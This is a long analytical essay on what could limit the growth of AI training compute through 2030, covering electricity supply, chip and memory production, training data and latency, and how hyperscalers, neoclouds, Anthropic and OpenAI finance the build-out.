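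Epoch calculated the power needed for a run of 2e29 FLOP by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose hardware is public. Meta trained it in 2024 with 4e25 FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips, which needed about 27 megawatts. The larger run would take 5,000 times as much computation, but Epoch expected chips to do four times as much computation per watt by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. The power needed would then grow only about 200-fold, to 6 gigawatts.

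Epoch expected American data centre capacity to grow from 40 gigawatts to 90. Other uses would take 60 of those, leaving 30 for AI. If the largest company had a third of the AI capacity and gave 80% of its share to one training run, that run would get about 8 gigawatts. On the central estimates, this was more than the run would need, but not by much.

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Joining the two takes a difficult manufacturing step called advanced packaging. In 2024, packaging and memory limited chip production more than processor manufacturing did. Epoch expected output to grow by 30 to 100% a year as suppliers expanded packaging and memory capacity. In its median projection, one developer could train on the equivalent of 100 million H100s, five times what a run of 2e29 FLOP needs.

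Text alone would not have provided enough data. Epoch estimated that the public web holds about 500 trillion tokens, some 30 times as many as the largest training sets of 2024. Developers normally increase model size in step with data, so 30 times the data allows about 900 times the compute, or up to 8e28 FLOP. Images and video might triple the usable data. Epoch left out synthetic data, which models generate, because the evidence that it works at large scale was mixed.

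Latency is the unavoidable delay within a training run. A model has to finish one batch of text before it starts the next. Each batch passes through the model's layers in order, and the chips pause at every layer to exchange results. More chips allow bigger batches, but above a certain size the extra text hardly improves each update. A very large run therefore needs so many batches in sequence that it can't finish in a reasonable time, however many chips the developer owns.

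The tightest limit sets the maximum size of a training run. Epoch gave each input a range of values and let some of them rise and fall together, since investors who paid for more chips would probably pay for more power too. It expected power to be the tightest limit, followed by chips. The combined figure of 2e29 is also the geometric midpoint of Epoch's range for power spread over several sites.

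Several of the study's assumptions have turned out too cautious. It started from 3 gigawatts of AI data centres in North America at the end of 2023 and assumed growth of 47% a year, which gives about 6.5 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the world total at about 30 gigawatts by then. The study's figure is about a fifth of that total, but North America's share is usually estimated at half or more.

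The latency limit has also moved further away. The study assumed batches of 60 million tokens, but Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) extrapolates from newer research to batches of 1.1 billion tokens for a very large dataset. The data limit is harder to judge now that developers put so much compute into reinforcement learning and synthetic data, neither of which needs more web data. IFP, an American think tank, considers data unlikely to be a meaningful bottleneck before 2030.

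The chip forecast has been the most accurate. If the number of chips grows 30 to 100% a year and new chips get 44% faster each year, new computing power grows 1.9x to 2.9x a year. Epoch AI has measured growth of about 2.5x a year since 2024.

### The case that electricity runs short first

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the electricity industry's research institute produced with Epoch AI, forecasts that the largest training run will need 1 to 2 gigawatts in 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030. In 2025 it needed 100 to 150 megawatts. The growth rate comes from three trends:

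$$\text{growth in power} = \frac{\text{growth in compute}}{\text{growth in efficiency} \times \text{growth in run length}} \approx \frac{4.2}{1.42 \times 1.15} \approx 2.6$$

Until 2025, the power needed for the largest training runs grew only 2.2x a year, because runs were quickly getting longer, which spread the computation over more days. EPRI expects run length to grow only 10 to 20% a year from now on, which would raise the power needed at any one time. The upper end of the forecast for 2030 is more than 1% of all American generating capacity. EPRI did not model whether utilities could supply that much, and isn't sure that a 10-gigawatt run will be feasible by then. Epoch AI adds that if runs can't get longer, compute might grow more slowly instead, and then the extra demand for power would not appear.

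*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz and colleagues, reaches a similar figure by a different method. In a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers, the number of chips in the leading machines grew 1.6x a year, hardware cost 1.9x and power 2x. If those rates continue, the leading machine of June 2030 will have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. The buildings would cost about another $90 billion. Pilz and colleagues thought companies could get the chips and the money, since 2 million chips would be at most 27% of a year's production and companies had already announced investments on that scale. They concluded that power would probably be the main constraint.

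The projection may even be too low. It implies that the leading machine in June 2026 will be equal to 500,000 H100s, less than half of what Epoch expected Colossus 2 to have in July 2026. The dataset also covers only 10 to 20% of all such machines, so a single new entry can shift the trend.

### From chips to gigawatts, and what the power costs

Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts. According to EPRI, the other equipment in the server roughly doubles that, and cooling and power conversion add another 10 to 30%. Using 20%, a data centre needs about 1,700 watts for each H100:

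$$700 \text{ W} \times 2 \times 1.2 = 1{,}680 \text{ W}$$

For the 200,000 chips at xAI's first Colossus site, this gives 336 megawatts, a little more than the 300 that Pilz and colleagues estimated. Newer chips do more work but also need more power. Epoch's figures imply about 2,700 watts per chip for a hypothetical cluster of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the machine projected for 2030 would need 4,500 watts per chip. That machine would have ten times as many chips as Colossus but need 30 times as much power.

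A machine drawing 9 gigawatts all year would consume about 79 billion kilowatt-hours. Epoch's 2024 study gives a price of 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour for American data centres, which makes the bill $6.9 billion a year. The hardware costs $200 billion, or $40 billion a year if it lasts five years, so electricity adds about 17%. If the price of electricity doubled, the owner would pay another $6.9 billion a year. The owner would lose almost as much if the machine stood idle for two months, because $3.3 billion of hardware is written off every month.

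A developer would therefore rather pay almost any plausible price for electricity than wait for it. Even building its own gas power stations would be affordable. Epoch estimated in 2024 that construction and fuel would add as much as 20% to the cost of H100s. It expected this to reach 40% by 2030, because computation per dollar has been improving faster than computation per watt.

### Queues, turbines and local opposition

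Money doesn't shorten the wait for grid power very much. Rabobank, a Dutch bank, puts the time needed to connect to the American grid at 36 to 84 months, while a data centre takes only 12 to 24 months to build. Power plants have to queue as well. Their median wait rose from less than 20 months for those connected in 2005 to 55 months by 2023, according to the magazine Works in Progress. Before connecting a new plant or customer, the grid operator has to study how it would change the flow of power and which lines need upgrading. The operator usually takes requests in the order they arrive, however valuable the project. Transmission lines typically take about ten years and large transformers up to two.

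Companies that want to generate their own power also have to wait for turbines. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* reports that manufacturers quote lead times as long as five to seven years, so a company that ordered a turbine in late 2026 might not receive it until after 2030.

Local opposition is growing too. Some places have imposed moratoria on data centres, and lawsuits now challenge these as unconstitutional, according to a Heatmap headline in the newsletter Faster, Please!. Texas, where OpenAI's Abilene site is, paused data-centre approvals in August 2026. Because construction takes one to two years, such a pause would mostly affect capacity due in 2028 or later.

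China has plentiful electricity but much less AI computing power than the United States. Americans who visit China's AI companies sometimes come back convinced that the United States has already lost on electricity. In *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025), one visitor says that people there took energy for granted, while Goldman Sachs warned that the American grid could choke the industry's growth. But Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their dataset and China 15%, largely because China can't buy the best American chips or the machines to make its own. In November 2026, Epoch estimated that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

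### Ways around the grid

A data centre with its own power station can open before the grid connection is ready. Estimates of on-site generation vary widely because they cover different stages of a project. Rabobank counts more than 130 gigawatts of proposals, over 80% of them gas. Cleanview found roughly 50 gigawatts of projects announced in 2025, though it warns that developers often plan several sites and intend to build only one. SemiAnalysis counts only binding equipment orders, which total 75 gigawatts, including about 20 from the second quarter of 2026. It expects 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity to be using on-site power by the end of 2026.

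Companies' orders are large, and they are the best guide to what will be built. Anthropic expects American AI to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028. Long waits for turbines matter less to a company already in the queue. But only about one in every 25 gigawatts ordered will have arrived by the end of 2026, and SemiAnalysis warns of substantial execution risk.

A cheaper solution would be to use the existing grid more fully. Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so many power stations stand idle most of the time. A study by Norris and colleagues, which Epoch cites, found that the American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their use for 22 hours a year, or 0.25% of their running time. That is more than EPRI expects all American AI to need in 2030. Still, SemiAnalysis expects on-site power to be the more common solution. It also describes hybrid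 sites in Texas that generate some of their own electricity and keep their access to the grid.

Spare capacity on the grid comes in pieces of a few hundred megawatts, so a 10-gigawatt training run could use it only by spreading over many sites. Each site would process its share of a batch of data and calculate how the model's weights should change. The sites would then combine their results over fibre-optic cable and update their copies of the model before starting the next batch.

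In a 2025 article, Epoch designed a training run split across 23 sites near under-used gas plants in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800-kilometre network. Each batch would take about 4.8 seconds to process, and the sites would then need about a quarter of a second to exchange results. A 100-day run would take at most five days longer than at a single site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion cost of the buildings. The run would reach 5e28 FLOP, a hundred times the compute of Grok 4.

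Developers already do this on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini models across several metropolitan areas, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites GPT-4.5 as a model that one company trained across many sites. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis puts Microsoft's contracts for fibre between its data centres at more than $10 billion. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that Microsoft and Google are linking sites of a gigawatt each.

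More sites also mean more permits and more things that can break during a run, so companies still prefer one large campus when they can get the power. Splitting a run across sites doesn't ease a national shortage of electricity, because 23 sites together need as much as one campus would for the same run.

A government could go further and requisition power. Epoch AI considered a national AI project that would use 7.4 gigawatts at Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania. The project would take around 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's, and Epoch expected chips to be the tighter limit for some time. Epoch had ranked power as the tightest limit in a 2024 study, but in a December 2025 newsletter it argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

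The replies are convincing about cost but less so about timing. Companies can afford all these solutions, so electricity is unlikely to hold growth at its 2026 level. But it could easily delay particular sites by a year or two, and if enough sites were delayed at once, compute growth would slow noticeably.

### Memory, packaging and chip factories

Developers that can't get power from the grid can buy generators, but they have no substitute for AI chips. Chip production depends on a few suppliers that need years to expand. In 2024 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, more than doubled its advanced packaging capacity, to about 34,000 wafers a month (wafers are the silicon discs that hold the chips). It planned to increase that by 60% a year through 2026, to about 87,000.

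Chips were still scarce in late 2026. In a November update in *Our latest work*, Epoch AI wrote that demand "continues to outstrip supply". Yet some suppliers were growing very fast. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second. Those chips have the computing power of 2 million H100s, or about a tenth of all the AI computing power that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

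Memory appears to be the scarcest part. In 2024 the makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had already sold nearly all their output until 2026, and they were expanding largely by converting production lines from ordinary memory. Memory has since become so expensive that TrendForce estimates it takes almost half of the cloud companies' capital expenditure. In October 2026 Epoch AI used memory supply to estimate how many AI agents the world could run. It estimated that the HBM shipped through 2027 would support 33 million to 171 million agents working at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. Developers can therefore stretch scarce memory by using smaller models.

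Better hardware can also stretch the limited supply. Epoch found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6x in a year, while raw computing power grew only 2.6x. Its index of that capacity counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. So the shortage has raised prices, but inference has kept growing.

The processors themselves have been easier to get. Epoch estimated that Nvidia's H100s would take only about 5% of the relevant TSMC capacity in 2024, so AI companies could get more by outbidding phone and laptop makers. Apple took around 90% of TSMC's most advanced output in 2023, which shows that one rich customer can buy most of the supply. Epoch calculated that devoting all of TSMC's advanced production to AI chips until 2030 would increase the largest possible training run about tenfold.

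That reserve will run out eventually. TSMC's total capacity grew only 8% a year from 2014 to 2023. If capacity keeps growing at that rate while AI's use of wafers grows 60% a year from that 5%, AI would need all of TSMC's capacity by about 2032. If capacity grows 20% a year, that would happen in about 2034. These dates are rough, since the 5% covers only one type of chip and newer chips use more silicon. After that point, AI could no longer take capacity from other products, and further growth would require new factories, which take four to five years each. A shortage of chip factories is therefore more likely to limit AI growth in the early 2030s than in 2028.

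### Which limit has applied so far

Different limits have applied at different times. Packaging and memory held back chip production in 2024. Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta would probably build larger clusters if it could get the energy. In 2026 memory became very expensive and construction fell behind.

Microsoft is the clearest case. It spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, less than the $50 billion it had expected. It said other companies had delivered some computing capacity late and that its overall plans had not changed, according to the Taiwanese report *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (UDN, 2026). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft also cut its full-year forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion for the same reason.

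Construction, rather than a lack of money, seems to have held Microsoft back. The company is unlikely to have used late suppliers as an excuse for spending less, because its finance chief, Amy Hood, expected it to spend more than $50 billion in the last quarter and still more in the first half of 2027. Meta raised the lower end of its own forecast in the same month.

It is less clear what held back Microsoft's suppliers. Some companies that rent out AI capacity, called neoclouds, buy their chips with borrowed money. They may deliver late because an electrical transformer hasn't arrived or because a lender has become nervous. Neither account of Microsoft's results identifies the cause. The shortfall is therefore good evidence about Microsoft's willingness to pay, but much weaker evidence about everyone else's.

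Building schedules leave little room for delay, and plans this large can slip by a year without being cancelled. Epoch AI found in November 2025 that several hyperscalers were aiming to have a gigawatt of capacity working less than two years after starting construction. Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre programme, had only 0.3 gigawatts running in April 2026, all of it at Abilene, though six more sites were under construction and Epoch projected over 9 gigawatts by 2029. Oracle plans to deliver 7 gigawatts and have more than 10 by the end of its 2028 financial year, roughly triple its current capacity.

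None of these shortages has come close to causing a stall. New chip capacity has kept growing about 2.5x a year throughout, and the power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. But however much funding they have, the leading developers can grow faster than the chip supply only while their share of it is rising.

### How a shortage becomes a financial limit

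In a physical shortage, buyers usually keep spending and bid up prices. If AI companies double their budgets but suppliers can deliver only 50% more equipment, the price of each unit rises by a third, and so does the revenue it has to earn to repay its buyer. Investors may refuse to fund the next round because of that price. To outsiders, they would seem to have lost faith in AI, even though the original cause was a shortage of memory or electricity.

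Higher prices also help some of the people who pay for the boom. A company that bought its chips before the shortage can charge more rent for them, which makes the earlier investment look better and may attract new money. Higher prices also give memory makers a reason to build more factories. The danger comes when those factories open and prices fall, because companies that bought at peak prices then have to compete with ones that paid much less.

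Doubts about AI companies' finances can also limit the supply of electricity. Epoch notes that utilities hesitate to build for very large AI customers because demand might fall or a young company such as OpenAI might go bankrupt and default on its contract. If a utility builds the lines and the customer disappears, somebody else has to pay for them. Forecasters have overestimated computing's demand for electricity before. Lovins (2025) recalls that in 1999 the American coal industry claimed information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020, and warns that the AI boom could lead to more than $100 billion of unnecessary construction. A utility wary of overbuilding will ask for guarantees or wait, which looks to the developer like a shortage of power.

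The richest companies avoid these shortages by committing money years ahead. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for 2026, and $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not started. It told investors that it had signed multi-year agreements to secure equipment, leases and energy. These commitments give Alphabet first claim on scarce supplies, but make it much harder to cut spending if AI revenue disappoints.

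## Whether the companies can still finance the build-out

Until 2026, the biggest American technology companies could pay for their data centres with cash from their own businesses. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle took in $542.9 billion of operating cash, which is what a business brings in before it pays for buildings and equipment, and spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, according to UA.News' *Big Tech cut share buybacks by 83% due to AI spending*. Their capital spending had not exceeded their operating cash before in data going back to 2011. The five companies now need some outside money, as OpenAI, Anthropic and the neoclouds always have.

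### Six sources of money

| Source | Who decides | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash | The company's managers | Falling profits from advertising, retail or cloud computing |
| Corporate bonds | Bond investors, guided by rating agencies | Doubts about repayment |
| Private credit and leases | Investment firms, banks and data-centre owners | Late construction, or a tenant that may not be able to pay |
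| Share sales | Existing shareholders and new investors | A share price too low to be worth selling at |
| Supplier finance | Chipmakers and cloud companies | Falling sales at the supplier |
| Government support | Legislators and officials | Opposition from voters |

A rich company normally spends its own cash first, then borrows, and sells shares only if more debt looks too expensive or too risky. A company that loses money, such as OpenAI, has to start with outside funding, such as loans or share sales.

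The sources of funding also depend on each other. If investors stopped buying AI developers' shares, the developers would have less to spend on cloud computing, which would reduce Amazon's and Microsoft's operating cash.

### The third quarter of 2026

Three of the four largest spenders had negative free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) in the third quarter, according to Finance.ua, citing the Financial Times. Fitzgerald gives the companies' full-year spending plans.

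| Company | Capital expenditure, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | –$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | –$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | –$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $207 billion | –$26 billion | $720–740 billion |

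Including Amazon's finance leases, Fitzgerald puts the quarter's total at slightly more than $210 billion, up 84% from a year earlier. Meta's free cash flow was negative for the first time since it went public in 2012. Alphabet's free cash flow slightly understates how well its business is doing, because the company also paid a European fine and bought inventory for its TPU chip sales. The four companies together still had $62 billion of free cash flow over the last twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

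The five companies, including Oracle, have already made the easiest saving by cutting share buybacks from $81.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $13.6 billion in the same months of 2026. Most of what they still pay shareholders is dividends, which total about $50 billion a year.

None of this has changed their plans. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company can fund it. Fitzgerald thinks the four could together spend $1 trillion in 2027.

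### How much growth operating cash can support

If the companies stopped raising outside money, their spending could grow only as far as operating cash allowed. With $g$ as the growth in operating cash:

$$\text{affordable growth in spending} = \frac{\text{operating cash} \times (1+g) - \text{dividends}}{\text{capital expenditure}} - 1$$

The five companies spent $230.4 billion in the latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. If they repeat those figures in the fourth quarter, they will have spent about $787 billion in 2026 and generated about $742 billion from operations. The table shows what that would mean for 2027.

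| Growth in operating cash, 2027 | Growth in spending it can support | To be raised if spending grows 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 29%, as in the first nine months of 2026 | 15% | $275 billion |
| 15% | 2% | $380 billion |
| None | –12% | $490 billion |

Large cloud companies issued $279 billion of debt in 2026, more than 2.5 times as much as in 2025, according to the German market report *CoreWeave Anleihen* (2026). That is slightly more than the first figure in the last column, $275 billion. But their operating cash nearly covered their capital expenditure in 2026, so they presumably borrowed much of the money to refinance old debts, build up reserves and invest in companies such as Anthropic. In 2027 they would need the $275 billion on top of whatever they need for those purposes.

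Spending growth of 50% also becomes harder to finance each year. If spending grew 50% again in 2028 and operating cash grew another 29%, the companies would have to raise about $590 billion that year. With borrowing, spending can therefore grow faster than operating cash for a year or two, but probably not until 2030.

After the first adjustment, companies relying on operating cash alone could increase their spending about as fast as that cash grew. If it grew 29% a year and hardware improved 1.4x a year, they would buy about 1.8 times as much new computing power each year as the year before. That would be slower than the recent rate of about 2.5 times, but far from a stall.

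The 29% assumption may be too generous. The Business Times' *Big Tech's US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* reports that Alphabet's advertising sales grew at their slowest pace in five quarters and sales at Amazon's online stores grew only 2%. Part of the reason for Alphabet's slowdown is that Google's AI answers and Gemini chatbot don't yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links. Cloud computing is growing much faster, with sales at Amazon's cloud division up 39%, but it also needs most of the new equipment.

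Other estimates of the gap vary widely. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports an analyst's projection that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate. If the total includes 2026, it leaves only about $1.1 trillion for 2027 and 2028 together, hardly more than Fitzgerald expects for 2027 alone, so the gap could be larger. According to *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*, J.P. Morgan Asset Management expected in August that cash flow and share sales would cover only about a quarter of the $5.5 trillion that hyperscalers invest in AI by 2030. The share seems unlikely to fall that low unless operating cash flow is much weaker than in 2026.

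### Bonds, loans and leases

Lenders now treat AI borrowers very differently from one another. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and gets repaid in full, so the yield rises when the price falls. *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031* gives these yields for 1 December 2026, all from one trading website:

| Borrower and year the bond falls due | Yield |
|---|---|
| Amazon, 2031 | 5.5% |
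| Nvidia, 2031 | 5.6% |
| Broadcom, 2035 | 6.4% |
| Oracle, 2035 | 8.7% |
| CoreWeave, 2031 | 16.2% |

According to the same report, the extra yield investors demand to hold Oracle's bonds instead of government bonds rose by 1.78 percentage points in three months, but by only 0.15 points for its four largest cloud competitors. Those four can clearly still borrow in the bond market.

A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower failing to pay. In late November its price reached a record for Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. The record doesn't mean much for Alphabet, whose borrowing costs have hardly moved. For CoreWeave, the largest neocloud to run into trouble with its lenders, it means a lot. In October, insuring $100 of its debt cost about $11.30 a year. If lenders would recover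 40% after a default, a common assumption, the probability of default within five years would be

$$1 - e^{-5 \times 0.113/0.6} \approx 61\%$$

Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* also puts CoreWeave's probability of default near 60%. The true probability is probably lower, because sellers of insurance against default charge extra for taking the risk. Bettors on the prediction market Polymarket gave CoreWeave a 28% chance of bankruptcy by 2029.

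CoreWeave has plenty of customers. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that its revenue grew 168% in a year, to $3.66 billion in the third quarter, and that its chief executive said it was largely sold out through 2027. Prices for its older chips rose 30 to 50% in one quarter. But CoreWeave paid $846 million in net interest in the third quarter, four times its operating income. Over nine months it spent $23.6 billion on capital projects while its operations brought in $5.6 billion, so it needed about $2 billion of new money every month.

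The yield on CoreWeave's 2031 bonds reached almost 18% on 25 November. The company says it won't issue more unsecured bonds (bonds backed only by its promise to pay) at such yields. It plans to use bank loans, its own cash and about $9 billion that customers will pay in advance over three months, according to ABC Money's *CoreWeave bond purchase* (2026).

CoreWeave can still borrow cheaply if a contract with a rich customer supports the loan. In early December it arranged a six-year loan of $4.35 billion at about 3 percentage points above the benchmark rate, according to *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*. The loan is secured by Nvidia chips that serve a contract with Meta. Lenders offered more than $10 billion. They apparently trust Meta to keep paying CoreWeave, even though they aren't sure CoreWeave will survive.

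Higher interest rates alone would not make most data centres unprofitable. In the earlier example of $700 billion of equipment that lasts five years, the owner needed $199 billion a year to earn a 10% return on capital. To earn 17.5%, roughly what CoreWeave's bondholders demanded, it would need about $231 billion a year, or 16% more. Rents for older chips rose by more than that in one quarter, although a neocloud can charge the new price only when a contract ends. The greater danger is that a neocloud can't refinance its debts when they fall due, even if its chips are fully rented.

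Credit conditions can also improve quickly. In June 2026 the data-centre builder Applied Digital sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds at 7% to build a site for CoreWeave, after paying 10% the previous November (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). By mid-October, CoreWeave's own bonds yielded 15%. Anyone who judged the build-out by June's bond prices would have been far too confident, and December's prices could be just as misleading in the other direction.

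Leases let a company use a data centre without first paying for it. Meta is putting up 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas and will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029, according to Fitzgerald. Other investors must provide the remaining $33 billion, so Meta's capital expenditure understates how much building depends on its credit. Such investors also bear some risk of delay. The rating agency S&P downgraded Edged Compute's secured bonds because late power lines had delayed the opening of its Chicago site until 2028.

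### Share sales: Anthropic and OpenAI

Alphabet's shares fell about 13% after its third-quarter results, which cut its market value by nearly $500 billion. Those figures imply that the company was still worth about $3.3 trillion, so the fall made it only slightly more expensive for Alphabet to raise money. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities. Even if they were all new shares, they would equal about 2.5% of its market value, compared with 2.2% before the fall.

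Share prices matter far more to developers that can't pay their bills without new investors. Anthropic was the first of them to go public. In early October, prospective buyers thought it might be worth up to $2 trillion. After technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, they were discussing valuations of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Two weeks later Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion including stock options.

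The price then swung sharply. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at about $97. By 25 November they were trading well below $83. On 3 December they were 45% above the offer price, or about $120, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic keeps the money it raised whatever happens to the price, but such swings make it harder for the next company to sell shares.

The offering raised $81.3 billion, of which $79.4 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders. Seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares at the same price, including $10 billion each from Google and Nvidia. In total, Anthropic expected to receive $104.8 billion after fees, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). That would pay for more than two and a half years of computing at the third quarter's rate. But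 Anthropic's compute spending has been quadrupling each year, and another year of that growth would bring it to about $160 billion a year, which the money can help pay for only if customers also pay much more.

Anthropic's customers were already paying more in October, when its revenue run rate rose by $10 billion to $81 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, so some of the spending OpenAI expected may have gone to Anthropic.

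OpenAI had a harder time with investors. It set out to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, but some investors resisted the price and others wanted to see first what Anthropic's shares would sell for, according to *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn* (Rai, 2026). OpenAI accepted a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had received about $11 billion when the first part of the round closed in November. The total may reach $20 billion, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. Even at the lower price, OpenAI's valuation is almost 50% higher than the one investors accepted in March.

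OpenAI ended September with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to cover three years of operating losses at the third quarter's rate if all of it is cash or easy to sell. Its computing contracts are a much bigger problem than its losses. It has agreed to buy $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, which averages almost $190 billion a year from 2027 to 2030, nearly four times its present revenue. At that rate, a $20 billion funding round would last less than six weeks. The payments probably start below that average and rise, so OpenAI has some time to find the money or renegotiate.

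### Suppliers as guarantors

Chipmakers have started to guarantee debts as well as invest in their customers. In August, Nvidia agreed to guarantee as much as $105 billion of OpenAI's lease payments at a planned campus in southern Ohio, where OpenAI will rent 8 gigawatts for 20 years. Nvidia is also helping Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone and other financial firms raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure, and could guarantee up to $125 billion of it, according to Banyan Hill's *Who's Going to Pay for the AI Boom?*, an investment newsletter.

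A guarantee from Nvidia makes a nervous lender more willing to finance a young company. But if OpenAI can't pay its rent, demand for AI chips has probably fallen, so Nvidia would owe billions just as its sales declined. Horowitz writes in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* that Nvidia's accounts list up to $118 billion of guarantees. If the Ohio leases are included in full, almost 90% of that depends on one customer.

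At most $13.5 billion of the $26 billion that Anthropic's suppliers committed was new money. Google's $10 billion and the chipmaker AMD's $2.5 billion count towards investments they had already promised.

Horowitz cites an International Monetary Fund count of 14 circular deals since 2023. They involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, and were linked to $1.4 trillion of future purchases. The debt makes these deals riskier than equity alone would, because a customer has to repay it even if AI revenue falls short.

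### The argument over government backing

Some investors expect the American government to step in if private money runs out. Banyan Hill argues that AI has become too important for Washington to stay out, and cites the federal land the Department of Energy is leasing for the Ohio campus. Supporters also say that the United States must not lose to China. President Trump has raised the possibility of a government stake in Nvidia, though buying existing shares from investors would give the company no new money.

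Critics think a rescue has already begun. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) uses law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt and covert bailouts. In an overt bailout, the government gives a failing company cash or guarantees its debts. In a covert one, it helps through looser rules, lower taxes or protection from competition.

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's main example of a covert bailout is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the Senate passed in November and which would make it easier to build data centres and power plants. They concede that nothing in the bill makes taxpayers pay AI companies' debts. Raskin and Kristina Karlsson (2026) object in *Comments from the Editors* that the bill would remove environmental rules that give the public a say, and that Congress is rushing it through before newly elected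 members take their seats.

This bill doesn't seem to be a bailout. Faster permits would help a company that has money but no electricity, but they would do little to reassure a lender who doubts that OpenAI can pay its rent. If they sped up construction, companies would also need to raise more money sooner. Another of the critics' examples is closer to a bailout. In the summer, the Securities and Exchange Commission signalled that it would exempt some data-centre debt from regulatory requirements, which would make the debt easier to package and sell. That could lower borrowing costs but would also spread losses more widely if the borrowers failed.

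Direct government support on the scale of the build-out would be politically difficult. Horowitz opposes it from the right, arguing that national security shouldn't be used to justify unlimited support for companies that borrowed too much or misjudged demand. Democrats won November's midterm elections, and Raskin and Karlsson argue that opposition to data centres played a critical part in the campaign. A financial panic could change minds, as one did in 2008, but a company that needs money for chips in 2027 can't rely on that happening.

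### Falling shares, dearer credit and cancelled orders

Falling share prices and rising bond yields reduce computing power only if they lead companies to cancel or postpone orders. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, the smallest share since May 2020, according to PYMNTS.

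The 52% is less alarming than it sounds, because one company could announce a small cut while the others spent much more. Business customers had also been more confident than investors. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies between May and July and found none who planned to cut their AI budgets. But the executives answered before the autumn sell-off, and they don't decide whether to buy AI companies' bonds.

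No large American cloud company appears to have announced a spending cut for lack of money by 4 December. Microsoft's $5 billion reduction was due to late deliveries. Two Chinese companies may also scale back. Alibaba's chief executive said on 19 November that the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres, and one of Reuters' sources expected Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026, according to Mint's *China's AI race*. The report attributes the companies' rethinking to tighter American restrictions on Nvidia chips, not to a lack of money.

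Early reports of a pullback can also be misleading. In April 2025, analysts noticed that Amazon had paused talks on some data-centre leases, after similar moves by Microsoft, and many took this as a sign of weak demand. Both companies said their plans hadn't changed, according to ITPro's *First Microsoft, now AWS*. The four largest companies spent $410 billion in 2025 and planned to spend $720 billion or more in 2026.

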